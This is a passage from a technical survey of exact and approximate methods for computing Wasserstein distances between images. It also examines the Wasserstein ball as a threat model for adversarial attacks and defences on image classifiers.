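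Bargetto, Della Croce and Scatamacchia (2026), in *An improved variant of the Iterated Inside Out algorithm*, adapt the method to images and report that it beats the earlier algorithms on DOTmark. Xu and Ma (2026) state in *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas-Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport* that it gives exact solutions for images of up to 512×512 pixels, where the full plan has 69 billion entries.

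Other exact solvers avoid the full plan by guessing which routes matter. *GridOT* (Rauch, 2025) improves a program by Bernhard Schmitzer. The program solves the problem on a small set of routes, updates the set, and repeats until the cost stops falling. Schmitzer proved that the final plan is optimal even when all routes are allowed. The first set comes from solving the problem on a coarser version of the images. If mass moves between two blocks of pixels in the coarse solution, the program allows routes between the individual pixels of those blocks.

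On DOTmark images from 32×32 to 128×128, Rauch's program was about two to four times as fast as Schmitzer's on an Intel i7-8700K. Schmitzer's program cannot handle pixels with no mass, so Rauch added 1 to every pixel value for the comparison. MNIST images are mostly black, so they would need the same adjustment in Schmitzer's older program.

*A Multiscale Primal-Dual Interior-Point Relaxation Method for Large-Scale Optimal Transport Problems* (2026) also works from coarse to fine, but solves each restricted problem with an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the set of valid plans. It computes ground distances only as needed, so it never has to hold the full table in memory.

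The 2026 version of Iterated Inside Out appears to be the fastest exact solver for DOTmark. That result is for squared straight-line distances, which are the usual choice on this benchmark and which Rauch also used. Squared distances correspond to p = 2, but most adversarial research uses p = 1. With p = 1 and the city-block distance, the problem can be solved on a network that connects only neighbouring pixels, and an ordinary network simplex is already fast.

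### Graphics processors and the meaning of "exact"

Xu and Ma can handle larger images by running their solver on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. With squared distances, their version for pixel grids took 0.04 seconds on average at 64×64 and 89 seconds at 1024×1024. The solver stops when the remaining error is below a tolerance, so it isn't exact in the sense that network simplex is. *Multilevel Optimal Transport* (2018) uses "exact" only for algorithms that finish in a finite number of steps.

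They measure that error as the gap between the cost of the plan and a lower limit from the dual, after scaling the largest ground distance to 1. Their default tolerance is 0.0001. With the city-block distance, the largest ground distance in a 32×32 image is 62, so the gap can be up to 0.006 in pixel units. In a 1024×1024 image it is 2,046, and the gap can reach 0.2, twice a typical attack budget of 0.1. That may be accurate enough to rank photographs, but not to check whether an image lies inside the ball. A tolerance of 0.000001 would be accurate enough for that check, but the computation then finished within half an hour for only 296 of the 418 pairs of 1024×1024 images they tried.

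A better formulation can also matter more than faster hardware. The general version of their solver, which reads the full table of ground distances, took 2.3 seconds for the city-block distance at 128×128 and 57 seconds at 256×256. In 2018, Bassetti and colleagues used neighbouring flows to compute exact answers in 0.35 and 6.7 seconds on an ordinary processor. The grid version of the solver would narrow or reverse that gap, since it was nine times as fast as the general one at 64×64 with squared distances. The graphics processor has a clearer advantage for the straight-line distance, because the general version handled 256×256 images in 101 seconds, while the 2018 method ran out of memory at that size.

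These methods are fast enough for a single pair of small images, but an attack must account for the distance repeatedly. At the speeds that Bassetti and colleagues measured, computing it once for each colour channel of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about a minute with the city-block distance and 37 minutes with the straight-line distance. With one such computation in each of 50 attack steps, the totals would be about 50 minutes and 31 hours. Adversarial training would multiply these totals again, even without counting the time needed for projection.

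## Computing the distance approximately

Researchers who need many distances or transport plans often accept some error in exchange for speed. The most popular approach changes the problem slightly so that a simple algorithm can solve it. Other methods replace the optimisation with a formula that approximates the distance.

### Adding entropy to the plan

Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, adds a reward for spreading mass over many routes:

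min over Π of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − γ h(Π), where h(Π) = −Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ,

with the same row and column constraints as before. The entropy h is higher for plans that spread mass more evenly, and γ sets how much this counts. (Cuturi writes λ for 1/γ.)

To solve the problem, attach a fee fᵢ to each row constraint and gⱼ to each column constraint, as in the dual, and set the derivative with respect to Πᵢⱼ to zero:

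Cᵢⱼ + γ(log Πᵢⱼ + 1) − fᵢ − gⱼ = 0.

Absorbing the constant γ into the fees and solving for the plan gives

Πᵢⱼ = e^((fᵢ + gⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/γ) = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where Kᵢⱼ = e^(−Cᵢⱼ/γ), uᵢ = e^(fᵢ/γ) and vⱼ = e^(gⱼ/γ). The best plan is therefore the fixed matrix K with each row and each column rescaled. For two 28×28 images, this leaves 1,568 unknown scaling factors instead of 614,656 plan entries.

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors by fixing the rows and columns in turn:

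1. Start with every vⱼ = 1.
2. Set uᵢ = xᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼvⱼ, which makes every row sum correct.
3. Set vⱼ = zⱼ / Σᵢ Kᵢⱼuᵢ, which makes every column sum correct but disturbs the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the row sums are close enough.

### A two-pixel example

Let x = (0.7, 0.3) and z = (0.4, 0.6), with a cost of 1 for moving a unit of mass between the pixels. The exact distance is 0.3. With γ = 1, K has 1 on its diagonal and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 elsewhere, so each row of K adds up to 1.368. The first round gives u = (0.512, 0.219) and then v = (0.675, 1.472). The column sums are now correct, and further rounds bring the row sums into line:

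| Round | First row sum | Second row sum | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.377 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 0.689 | 0.311 | 0.369 |
| 3 | 0.698 | 0.302 | 0.375 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.376 |

The final plan moves 0.338 to the right and 0.038 to the left. The 0.038 moved left cancels 0.038 of the amount moved right, and these two flows account for the whole excess of 0.076 over the exact distance.

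Entropic regularisation also gives an image a nonzero distance from itself. With γ = 1, the regularised plan from x to x has a transport cost of 0.238, because it swaps mass between the pixels even though none needs to move.

### Small γ needs more rounds and can underflow

A smaller γ brings the cost closer to the exact distance, but the algorithm takes longer to settle:

| γ | Cost of the final plan | Rounds to get within 1% of that cost |
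|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.376 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.314 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 12 |

Cuturi saw the same trade-off on larger problems. On 1,600 pairs of MNIST digits, the regularised distance stayed about 10% above the exact distance even for small γ. Cuturi did not consider this gap a defect, since the regularised distance classified digits more accurately than the exact one.

The same paper reports that the algorithm was more than 100,000 times faster than exact solvers on large problems. That figure comes from tests on random histograms with random costs, which used a loose stopping rule and compared the algorithm with the programs of Rubner and colleagues and of Pele and Werman. LEMON's network simplex is clearly faster than Rubner's code, so the advantage over a good exact solver is probably smaller.

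A small γ can also cause numerical errors. Double-precision arithmetic rounds e^(−a) to zero once a exceeds about 745. In a 28×28 image, opposite corners are 38.2 pixels apart, so their entry in K rounds to zero when γ falls below about 0.05. If all the entries that a pixel needs round to zero, computing its scaling factor requires dividing by zero.

The remedy is to store the fees instead of the scaling factors. Step 2 becomes

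fᵢ = γ log xᵢ − γ log Σⱼ e^((gⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/γ),

and step 3 changes in the same way. Before computing the sum, the program subtracts the largest exponent from all of them and adds it back after taking the logarithm. The largest term is then exactly 1, so the sum can neither overflow nor vanish. Each round takes longer because the program has to recompute the exponentials. Black pixels need separate treatment, since log 0 is undefined. Cuturi's program drops empty pixels from the source image, and Xu and Ma add 10⁻¹² to every pixel and rescale.

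### From an unfinished run to a valid plan

Stopping early can make the computed distance far too small. In the two-pixel example with γ = 0.1, the plan after one round gives a distance of only 0.00007, because almost all the mass stays where it is. The plan's column sums are correct, but its row sums are 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.7 and 0.3.

*Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet, 2017) gives a simple repair. It scales down any row that carries too much mass, then any column that does, and distributes the missing mass in proportion to the remaining shortages. In the example, this halves the second row and sends the missing 0.3 from the first pixel to the second. The repaired plan has a transport cost of 0.300. With only two pixels, the missing mass has few other places to go, but in a large image the repair may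 send it a long way.

They also prove a bound on how far the result is from the optimum. To keep the error to at most δ, one sets γ = δ/(4 log n), runs the algorithm until the row and column sums are off by at most δ/(8 max C) in total, and then repairs the plan. The running time is at most proportional to n²(max C)³ log n / δ³. "Near-linear" means linear in the n² entries of the cost table, apart from logarithms, so the running time is still quadratic in the number of pixels.

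The guarantee helps little in choosing settings for images. For a 28×28 image and δ = 0.01, it requires a γ of about 0.0004, which is so small that the K entries round to zero even for neighbouring pixels. The proof then limits the number of rounds to about 4 × 10¹⁴, but real runs stop far sooner, and Altschuler and colleagues note that much larger values of γ work in practice. They also propose a variant, Greenkhorn, that corrects only the worst row or column at each step. On ten random pairs of MNIST images, it approached the required sums faster than Sinkhorn's algorithm.

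### Bounding the distance from both sides

A repaired plan gives an upper bound on the distance, and the fees give a lower bound. After step 3, every column of the plan adds up to zⱼ, which is at most 1, so no entry exceeds 1. Each entry equals e^((fᵢ + gⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/γ), so fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ Cᵢⱼ. The fees therefore satisfy the dual's constraints, so the contractor's bill cannot exceed the true distance.

This lower limit can be useless on its own. In the two-pixel example with γ = 1, it is −0.83. Replacing each fᵢ with the smallest value of Cᵢⱼ − gⱼ, which is the largest value the constraints allow, raises the limit to 0.279. The exact distance, 0.3, is then known to lie between 0.279 and 0.376, even with such heavy regularisation. Xu and Ma use this replacement to decide when their solver can stop.

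Bobrutsky and Moscovich (2025), in *Quantization-based Bounds on the Wasserstein Metric*, bound the distance by merging square blocks of pixels and solving the smaller problem exactly. If they define the distance between two blocks as the shortest distance between any of their pixels, the result is a lower bound. If they use the average distance, weighted by where the mass sits, it is an upper bound. They tighten both bounds by enlarging the coarse plan or the coarse fees to full size and correcting them there. On DOTmark, they report errors below 2%, with speedups over entropic regularisation of up to 10 times for upper bounds and up to 100 times for lower bounds.

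DOTmark compares different pictures, though, and shrinking the images can hide the small differences between an image and its attacked copy. When a grey row turns into alternating bright and black pixels, every two-pixel block keeps its total, so the shortest-distance method gives zero instead of 0.5.

### Blurring instead of multiplying

Each half-round multiplies the matrix K by a list of n numbers, which normally takes n² multiplications. On a pixel grid with the city-block distance, K splits into a horizontal and a vertical factor:

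Kᵢⱼ = e^(−|Δx|/γ) × e^(−|Δy|/γ).

The program can therefore apply K along the columns first and then along the rows. This is a convolution, the same operation as blurring a picture. Working in two passes cuts the multiplications from 614,656 to 43,904 for a 28×28 image, and by a factor of 512 for a 1024×1024 image. Squared distances also split this way, which makes K an ordinary Gaussian blur, but the straight-line distance does not because of its square root.

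According to *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018), repeated blurring can handle problems with about 100 million points, but only when the points lie on a grid.

### The wavelet sum

The wavelet formula of Shirdhonkar and Jacobs comes from the dual, where the distance is the largest value of Σ φᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ) for any φ with a slope of at most 1. A wavelet transform rewrites a picture as a sum of small wave patterns of different sizes and positions. For suitable wavelets, limiting the slope of φ is roughly equivalent to limiting each of its coefficients φ_λ separately:

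|φ_λ| ≤ 2^(−2j) in two dimensions,

where λ labels a pattern and j its scale, with larger j for finer patterns. The maximum is then easy to find, because each φ_λ should be as large as its limit allows and have the same sign as the matching coefficient p_λ of the difference x − z. The result is

W(x, z) ≈ Σ 2^(−2j) |p_λ|.

The program only has to transform the difference and add up the weighted coefficients, which takes time proportional to the number of pixels.

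Shirdhonkar and Jacobs prove that the ratio between this sum and the true distance stays between two constants. The guarantee is loose, since in one dimension the upper constant is 4.4 to 13.8 times the lower one, depending on the wavelet. In tests on random 16×16 histograms, the typical error was 13% to 20% after they scaled the sum to match the true distance on average. They leave out the coarsest part of the transform because that gives the tightest proven constants. This omission may explain the trouble with translation that Craig and Yu found.

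The sum is useful for computing very many distances. *Wasserstein K-Means for Clustering Tomographic Projections* (2020) compares every image with every cluster centre at many rotations. An exact comparison of two 100×100 images took about 5 seconds on one processor core, so the paper uses wavelets instead.

### Embedding images into ℓ1

Indyk and Thaper's method replaces each image with a longer list of numbers, so that the ℓ1 norm of the difference between two lists approximates the earth mover's distance between the images. It lays a randomly shifted grid over the image and records the mass in each cell, multiplied by the cell's width. It then merges the cells into ones twice as wide and records again, repeating until the cells are as large as the image.

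Mass that moves one pixel always leaves its one-pixel cell, but it leaves a cell of width w with probability 1/w. Leaving the cell changes the list by 2w per unit of mass, so the expected change is 2 at every level. Summed over all levels, the expected change grows with the logarithm of the image's width. Lecture slides from Columbia University state the general theorem that, for a grid of Δ×Δ points, the expected ℓ1 difference is at least the true distance and at most a constant times log Δ times that distance.

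The theorem concerns an average over all random shifts, and the estimate from a single shift can be far off. In a row of 32 pixels, moving a unit of mass by one pixel changes the list by 2 if only the finest cells separate the two positions, but by 126 if cells of every size separate them.

Shirdhonkar and Jacobs compared the two formulas with the earth mover's distance on colour histograms of 1,000 photographs, averaging the Indyk–Thaper method over five shifts:

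| Method | Typical error | Time to prepare one image | Time to compare two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | – | 0.92 s | 63 ms |
| Wavelet sum | 18% | 2.35 s | 0.11 ms |
| Indyk–Thaper | 43% | 0.51 s | 22 ms |

To save time, they reduced each histogram to 64 clusters before computing the earth mover's distance, but they applied the approximations to the full histograms. Some of the measured error may therefore come from the clustering. In retrieval, the wavelet sum did almost as well as the earth mover's distance, and both did better than Indyk and Thaper's method, so the errors in individual distances evidently had little effect on the ranking.

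### Sliced distances

The earth mover's distance is easy to compute in one dimension, and sliced distances take advantage of this. For each direction, the method projects every pixel onto a line in that direction, sorts the projected positions, and applies the cumulative formula. This takes time proportional to n log n for n pixels. The sliced distance is the average over all directions, estimated in practice from a random sample.

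Projecting two points onto a line never moves them further apart, so any transport plan moves mass no farther on the line than in the image. Peyré uses this argument to show that the sliced distance never exceeds the true one. The argument holds for each direction, so a sample of directions also gives a lower bound, and the largest distance in the sample gives the tightest one.

Translating an image by t shifts its projection onto a line by |t| times the cosine of the angle between t and the line. Averaged over all directions in the plane, this shift is 2/π ≈ 0.64 of the true distance. *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures* (2026) derives such formulas for any dimension. Multiplying by π/2 would correct the result for translations, but not for other changes. For example, if a uniform 32×32 image turns into a checkerboard of black and double-bright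 pixels, the true distance is 0.5, but the horizontal and vertical projections do not change because every row and column keeps its total. Only projections onto lines close to the diagonals change much.

Bonnotte proved in 2013 that, for distributions in d dimensions within a fixed radius, the true distance is at most a constant times the sliced distance to the power 1/(d + 1). Carlier and colleagues improved the power to 1/d in 2025 and showed that no higher power is possible. Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, quote that result for three or more dimensions, while *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures* also includes two dimensions, which is the case for pixel positions. In two dimensions the power would be 1/2, so the true distance could be on the order of 0.01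 when the sliced distance is only 0.0001.

The problem remains when only the direction with the largest result is used. Niles-Weed and Shkrob prove that the best possible power is then 2/(d + 2), which is again 1/2 for images. They also prove a much tighter relation when each bit of mass moves to the nearest point that holds mass in the target. In most photographs, every pixel has some brightness, so the nearest such point is always the pixel itself and the condition holds only for identical images.

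### Which methods return a plan

An approximate distance is enough for a search engine, but an attack that has to move mass needs a transport plan. To check whether an image lies inside a Wasserstein ball, one needs to know whether the approximation overestimates or underestimates the true distance.

| Method | Returns a valid plan | Relation to the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn, run to the limit | Yes | Never below |
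| Sinkhorn, stopped early | Only after repair | Either side, or never below after repair |
| Fees from Sinkhorn | No | Never above |
| Coarse grid, average distance | Yes, by spreading mass within blocks | Never below |
| Coarse grid, shortest distance | No | Never above |
| Wavelet sum | No | Either side |
| Indyk–Thaper, before rescaling | No | Not below on average |
| Sliced distance | No | Never above |

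An image is provably inside the ball if an upper bound on its distance is within the budget, and provably outside if a lower bound exceeds the budget. The wavelet sum gives neither bound without its loose constants.

*Efficient approximation of Earth Mover's Distance* (2024) describes another way to get a plan, by repeatedly searching for nearest neighbours. In tests on image classification and retrieval, this method was 44 to 135 times faster than an exact implementation.

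### Graphics processors in 2025 and 2026

Sinkhorn's algorithm consists of many identical sums, which suits graphics processors. *FlashSinkhorn* (2026) speeds up the logarithmic version for squared distances by keeping small blocks of the calculation in the processor's fastest memory. On an A100, it ran up to 32 times as fast as earlier solvers that also avoid storing the full table. *cuRegOT* (2026) uses Newton-type steps, which account for the problem's curvature, and saves time by reusing the pattern of non-zero entries between steps.

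Xu and Ma provide the broadest comparison. On 64×64 DOTmark images with squared distances, the blurring version of Sinkhorn's algorithm took 0.0036 seconds with γ at 1% of the largest cost, and 0.025 seconds at 0.1%. Their own solver took 0.040 seconds. They measure accuracy by the largest of three errors: the error in the row and column sums, the error in the dual constraints, and the gap between the plan's cost and the bill. By this measure, Sinkhorn's error was about 1,600 times their solver's at the 1% setting and 130 times at 0.1%. Poor fees can also raise this error, however, so the plan's cost may be more accurate than these ratios suggest.

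Blurring scales very well with image size. Going from 32×32 to 1024×1024 images multiplied the number of pixels by 1,024 but the running time by only about 10 to 13. With the regularisation strength at 0.01% of the largest cost, however, the method failed to return finite fees for 19% to 37% of image pairs with squared distances and 65% to 90% with the city-block distance. Xu and Ma ran it without logarithms, so these failures come from underflow rather than a limit of entropic regularisation.

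Their own solver uses almost the same row and column scaling, but each round starts from the previous plan multiplied by K instead of from K alone. After k rounds the plan has the form uᵢ e^(−kCᵢⱼ/η) vⱼ, where η is a fixed step size. This is the form of a regularised plan with γ = η/k, so the regularisation weakens with each round. There is no general proof that the method converges, and Ma constructed a problem with 72 sources and 12 destinations on which it never converges from one starting point.

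The fastest Sinkhorn setting is too coarse for typical attack budgets. In a 32×32 image with the city-block distance, γ is 0.62 when set to 1% of the largest distance between pixels. The regularised plan from a uniform grey image to itself then gives a distance of about 0.8 instead of zero, which is eight times a budget of 0.1. At 0.1%, this error practically disappears. But the exact city-block distance takes only milliseconds to compute for images this small, so there is little reason to approximate a single distance. Sinkhorn's algorithm is more useful when images are larger or when an attack needs many plans at once, and Wong and colleagues adapted its row and column scaling to projection.

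## The Wasserstein ball as a threat model

In 2019, Wong and colleagues proposed a threat model in which an attacker may turn an image x into any image whose earth mover's distance from x is at most ε. These images form the Wasserstein ball around x. How well the ball works as a threat model depends on which images it contains at the values of ε that researchers use.

### The case for the ball

Researchers already knew that small rotations and shifts can fool classifiers, but a threat model built from named changes covers only the changes on its list. The Wasserstein ball needs no such list because it is as general as an ℓp ball, and it also takes the layout of the image into account. Wong and colleagues argue that it naturally covers scaling, rotation, translation and distortion. In an MNIST example, their Wasserstein attack changed the image around the digit's strokes, while an ℓ∞ attack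 also altered the black background.

The ball is also convex, which means it contains every blend of any two images in it. Suppose one plan turns x into z₁ and another turns x into z₂, both within the budget. The average of the two plans turns x into the average of z₁ and z₂, and its transport cost is the average of the two plans' costs, so it is also within the budget. Every image outside the ball therefore has exactly one nearest image inside, and projected gradient descent needs this for its projection step. The attack can still be hard, because the classifier's loss can have many separate peaks within the ball.

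Because the Wasserstein ball is convex, it also contains blended images that no camera movement would produce. By the dual formula, a blend with a share t of another image z and a share 1 − t of x is at distance t × W(x, z) from x. For example, blending 90% of the original with 10% of a copy shifted by one pixel gives a distance of exactly 0.1. The blend looks like a faint double exposure, and shifting the original by a tenth of a pixel with linear interpolation produces the same image.

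### What a budget allows

Wong and colleagues describe ε = 0.5 on MNIST as moving half the mass by one pixel, or less mass further. They raised ε until the classifier failed, from 0.3 up to at most 2 on MNIST and from 0.001 up to at most 0.53 on CIFAR-10. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) uses fixed values of ε, from 0.1 to 0.5 on MNIST and from 0.001 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It sets the limit to ε times the image's total mass, which is equivalent to scaling the image to a total of 1 and using ε as the limit.

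| Budget ε | Mass that can move one pixel | Mass that can move ten pixels | Shift of the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 1/200 of a pixel |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 1/10 of a pixel |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% | half a pixel |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | one pixel |

To save time and memory, the attacks in both papers let mass move only within a 5×5 neighbourhood, so it travels at most two pixels in each direction. The resulting images are still inside the ball, but the attacks search only part of it. As *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* points out, a transport plan restricted this way cannot shift an image by more than two pixels, however large the budget.

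That paper multiplies ε by the number of pixels, which gives the number of pixels of average brightness whose mass an attacker can move by one pixel. For a 32×32 image, ε = 0.005 gives about 5, so an attacker could empty five pixels of a uniform grey image into their neighbours. For a 224×224 image, the same ε gives about 250. A fixed ε therefore lets an attacker alter more pixels in a larger image, although each one-pixel move is shorter relative to the picture.

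For colour images, the formula in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* scales each of the three channels to a total of 1 and adds up their distances, so a one-pixel shift would have a distance of 3 instead of 1. However, the distances the paper reports for shifted CIFAR-10 images, such as 3.7 for a shift of 6.4 pixels, look too small for such a sum.

### The brightness flaw

The 2019 definition scales images to the same total pixel value before comparing them, so it ignores overall brightness. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) describes an attack that exploits this by dividing every pixel value by 30. The dimmed image is at distance zero from the original, so it is inside every Wasserstein ball around the original, however small. The MNIST classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed test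 images.

White ink in these images drops from 1 to about 0.03, and a person might also struggle to read the digits on an ordinary screen. The attack shows that the definition sets no limit on dimming. It does not invalidate the 2019 experiments, because Wong and colleagues' attack restored each image's original total.

Moving mass onto a bright pixel can also push it above the maximum value of 1. Wong and colleagues clipped such pixels back to 1, as is usual with ℓp attacks. But clipping removes mass, and Wu and colleagues note that the distance is then undefined because the two images no longer have equal totals. Rescaling the images to equal totals allows a comparison, but the clipped image may then lie outside the ball. This rarely happened with the 2019 attack, which often used less than half of its budget. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* found that stronger attacks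 with the same clipping produced images that exceeded the budget by 50% on average, and sometimes by more than 200%.

The corrected ball adds two conditions:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x′‖₁ = ‖x‖₁, and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i}.

The first new condition keeps the total mass the same, and the second keeps every pixel within the valid range. Both conditions preserve convexity. The second matters most for images with many white pixels, which cannot receive more mass. For an all-white image, the corrected ball contains only the image itself.

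For colour images, the definition as written still allows a visible change at zero distance. Suppose the red and green channels have equal totals and no green value exceeds 2/3. Halving every red value and raising every green value by half then keeps all values in range and gives the picture a green tint. The image's total and the pattern within each channel are unchanged, so the distance is zero. Requiring each channel to keep its own total rules this out, and attacks that move mass only within channels always meet that requirement.

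The corrected ball also excludes some harmless changes, such as making an image 1% brighter, whereas the original allowed any change in overall brightness. It rules out most scaling too, although Wong and colleagues had listed scaling among the changes the ball covers. For example, enlarging a white square on a black background from 10×10 to 11×11 pixels raises its mass from 100 to 121, which puts the new image outside the corrected ball at any radius. A distance that adds a penalty for created or destroyed mass, such as the flat norm, could allow small changes of this kind.

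### A one-pixel shift exceeds most budgets

Shifting an image by one pixel gives an earth mover's distance of 1 if no mass leaves the frame, which is 200 times the largest budget (0.005) that Wu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 5° gives an average distance of 0.8, also far above that budget. If the distance shrinks in proportion to the angle, the budget allows a rotation of about 0.03°.

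Wu and colleagues argue that a slight translation or rotation usually changes the Wasserstein distance little but may change an ℓp norm drastically. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't mean that every ball used in experiments contains visible shifts. Some of the balls used on MNIST do. Wong and colleagues tried budgets of up to 2, and *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* reports tests up to about the same level and training with budgets that grow to 10. Budgets for photographs are often far smaller, because undefended classifiers already fail at them. With a budget of 0.005, the strongest attack by Wu and colleagues reduced a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.4%.

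The most damaging images within these budgets do not look like small shifts either. Wong and colleagues found that their perturbations followed the shapes in an image, and took this as a sign that the distance captures the image's structure. Wu and colleagues attribute this pattern to heavy entropic regularisation, which spreads mass over many routes. Their more accurate attacks tended to move only a few pixels, and strengthening the regularisation reproduced the perturbations that follow shapes.

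This is what one would expect from an attacker with a limited budget. If moving a unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j raises the loss by gⱼ − gᵢ, the most efficient moves have the largest gain per unit of work, (gⱼ − gᵢ)/Cᵢⱼ. As long as these gains stay roughly constant, the attacker should empty the pixels with the best moves before taking mass from any others.

### Would better defences allow larger budgets?

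*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* tests whether training against Wasserstein attacks also protects a classifier from ordinary shifts, rotations and blur, and finds that it mostly does not. On MNIST images shifted by 10% of their width, the defended classifier's accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 85.8% for a standard one. The clear exception was blur on CIFAR-10, where the defence raised accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5% for the mildest blur. There was a smaller gain on CIFAR-10 images rotated by 20°, from 64.1% to 70.6%.

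The researchers reply that adversarial training does not yet protect against a large enough radius, and that better defences should also make classifiers robust to natural changes. This is correct in principle, because a classifier that withstood every perturbation in a corrected ball of radius 1 would withstand every one-pixel shift that keeps all the mass in the frame.

But a ball that large also contains much more drastic changes. With a budget of 1, an attacker could turn a flat grey area into black and bright stripes two pixels wide, or move 20% of a digit's ink by five pixels. The second change could redraw a whole stroke and turn some digits into others. The classifier's original answer would then be wrong, so no defence could or should withstand every change in the ball. Better training alone therefore can't make classifiers robust to larger budgets, at least on MNIST.

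The other option is to restrict which movements count. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* suggests limiting the variance of the movement,

Σ Πᵢⱼ ‖pⱼ − pᵢ‖² − ‖Σ Πᵢⱼ (pⱼ − pᵢ)‖²,

where pᵢ is the position of pixel i. For a translation this is zero, because all the mass moves by the same vector. The difficulty is that the limit is not convex. A plan that moves everything one pixel left has zero variance, and so does one that moves everything one pixel right, but their average has a variance of 1. The measure also suits rotations poorly. In a rotation about the centroid, the movements cancel out on average, so the variance is as high as for a blur that moves the same amounts of mass by the same distances.

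### Rotations, translations and smooth displacements

Other threat models describe movement directly. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker choose only a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a rotation angle. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If no mass leaves the frame, a 3-pixel shift in one direction gives an earth mover's distance of 3, which is 600 times a budget of 0.005.

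With so few choices, an attacker can try them all. Engstrom and colleagues tested 5 shifts along each axis and 31 angles, or 775 combinations per image. This lowered the accuracy of standard classifiers from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Attacks that followed the gradient were much weaker, because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shifts vary. Training against ℓ∞ attacks did not make classifiers robust to rotations and shifts.

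Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, give the attacker more freedom. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the original, and if that point falls between pixels, the value is a weighted average of the four nearest. To keep the distortion smooth, the attack adds a penalty for differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

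Σₚ Σ_q √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²),

where q runs over the neighbours of pixel p, and Δu and Δv are the two components of the displacement. A translation has no penalty at all, and a small rotation has only a small one, because neighbouring pixels move almost together.

In one study, 93 participants judged the distorted image more realistic than the original in 47% of 2,740 comparisons, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference. The attack fooled adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers 28% to 50% of the time, while two pixelwise attacks on the same classifiers succeeded at most 23% of the time.

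Apart from interpolation, both methods move pixels without splitting their mass, much as Monge required. A transport plan can split a pixel's mass among several places, so the Wasserstein ball also contains blurs and double exposures. Spatial transformations copy pixel values and need not preserve total mass. For example, they can enlarge a white square and keep it white, which adds mass. A transport plan preserves mass, so it can enlarge the square only by making it greyer. Neither kind of threat model therefore contains the other.

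The Wasserstein ball sets a fixed limit on distortion, which is an advantage over the smooth displacements of Xiao and colleagues, whose penalty discourages large distortions but does not cap them. Without a limit, there is no definite set of images for a defence to withstand. Engstrom and colleagues set explicit limits, but only for rotations and shifts.

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* describes this as a spectrum from specific to general threat models, and suggests that training on randomly altered images is an effective defence at the specific end. However, Engstrom and colleagues found that training with random rotations and shifts largely solved the problem on MNIST but left accuracy on ImageNet at 34% under the strongest attack. Their best defence raised this to 56% by training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and classifying each test image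 by a majority vote over several transformed copies. Even a threat model with three parameters is therefore hard to defend against on photographs.

### Moving a dataset instead of an image

"Wasserstein robustness" often refers instead to distributionally robust optimisation, where the ball surrounds the distribution of a whole dataset and the mass that moves is the probability of each example.

| | Ball around an image | Ball around a dataset |
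|---|---|---|
| Mass | Pixel intensity | Probability of an example |
| Moves between | Pixel positions | Whole images |
| Ground distance | Distance between positions | Usually based on a pixelwise norm |
| Budget | Separate for each image | Shared across the dataset, unless p = ∞ |

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the data. Moving an example from z₀ to z has a cost c(z, z₀), typically a squared norm of z − z₀. Changing a label has infinite cost, so labels stay fixed.

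Because all the examples share one budget, the attacker's problem is hard to solve directly. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the budget with a fixed price γ per unit of cost. For each example, the attacker now solves

max over z of [loss(z) − γ c(z, z₀)],

without having to consider the others. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, this expression has a single peak, which gradient steps can find. The method gives an upper limit on the average loss over every distribution in the ball, but does not guarantee the answer for any particular image.

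This ground distance is usually based on a pixelwise norm, so it does not depend on how far brightness moves within an image. Wong and colleagues drew the distinction in 2019, but the two uses still have similar names.

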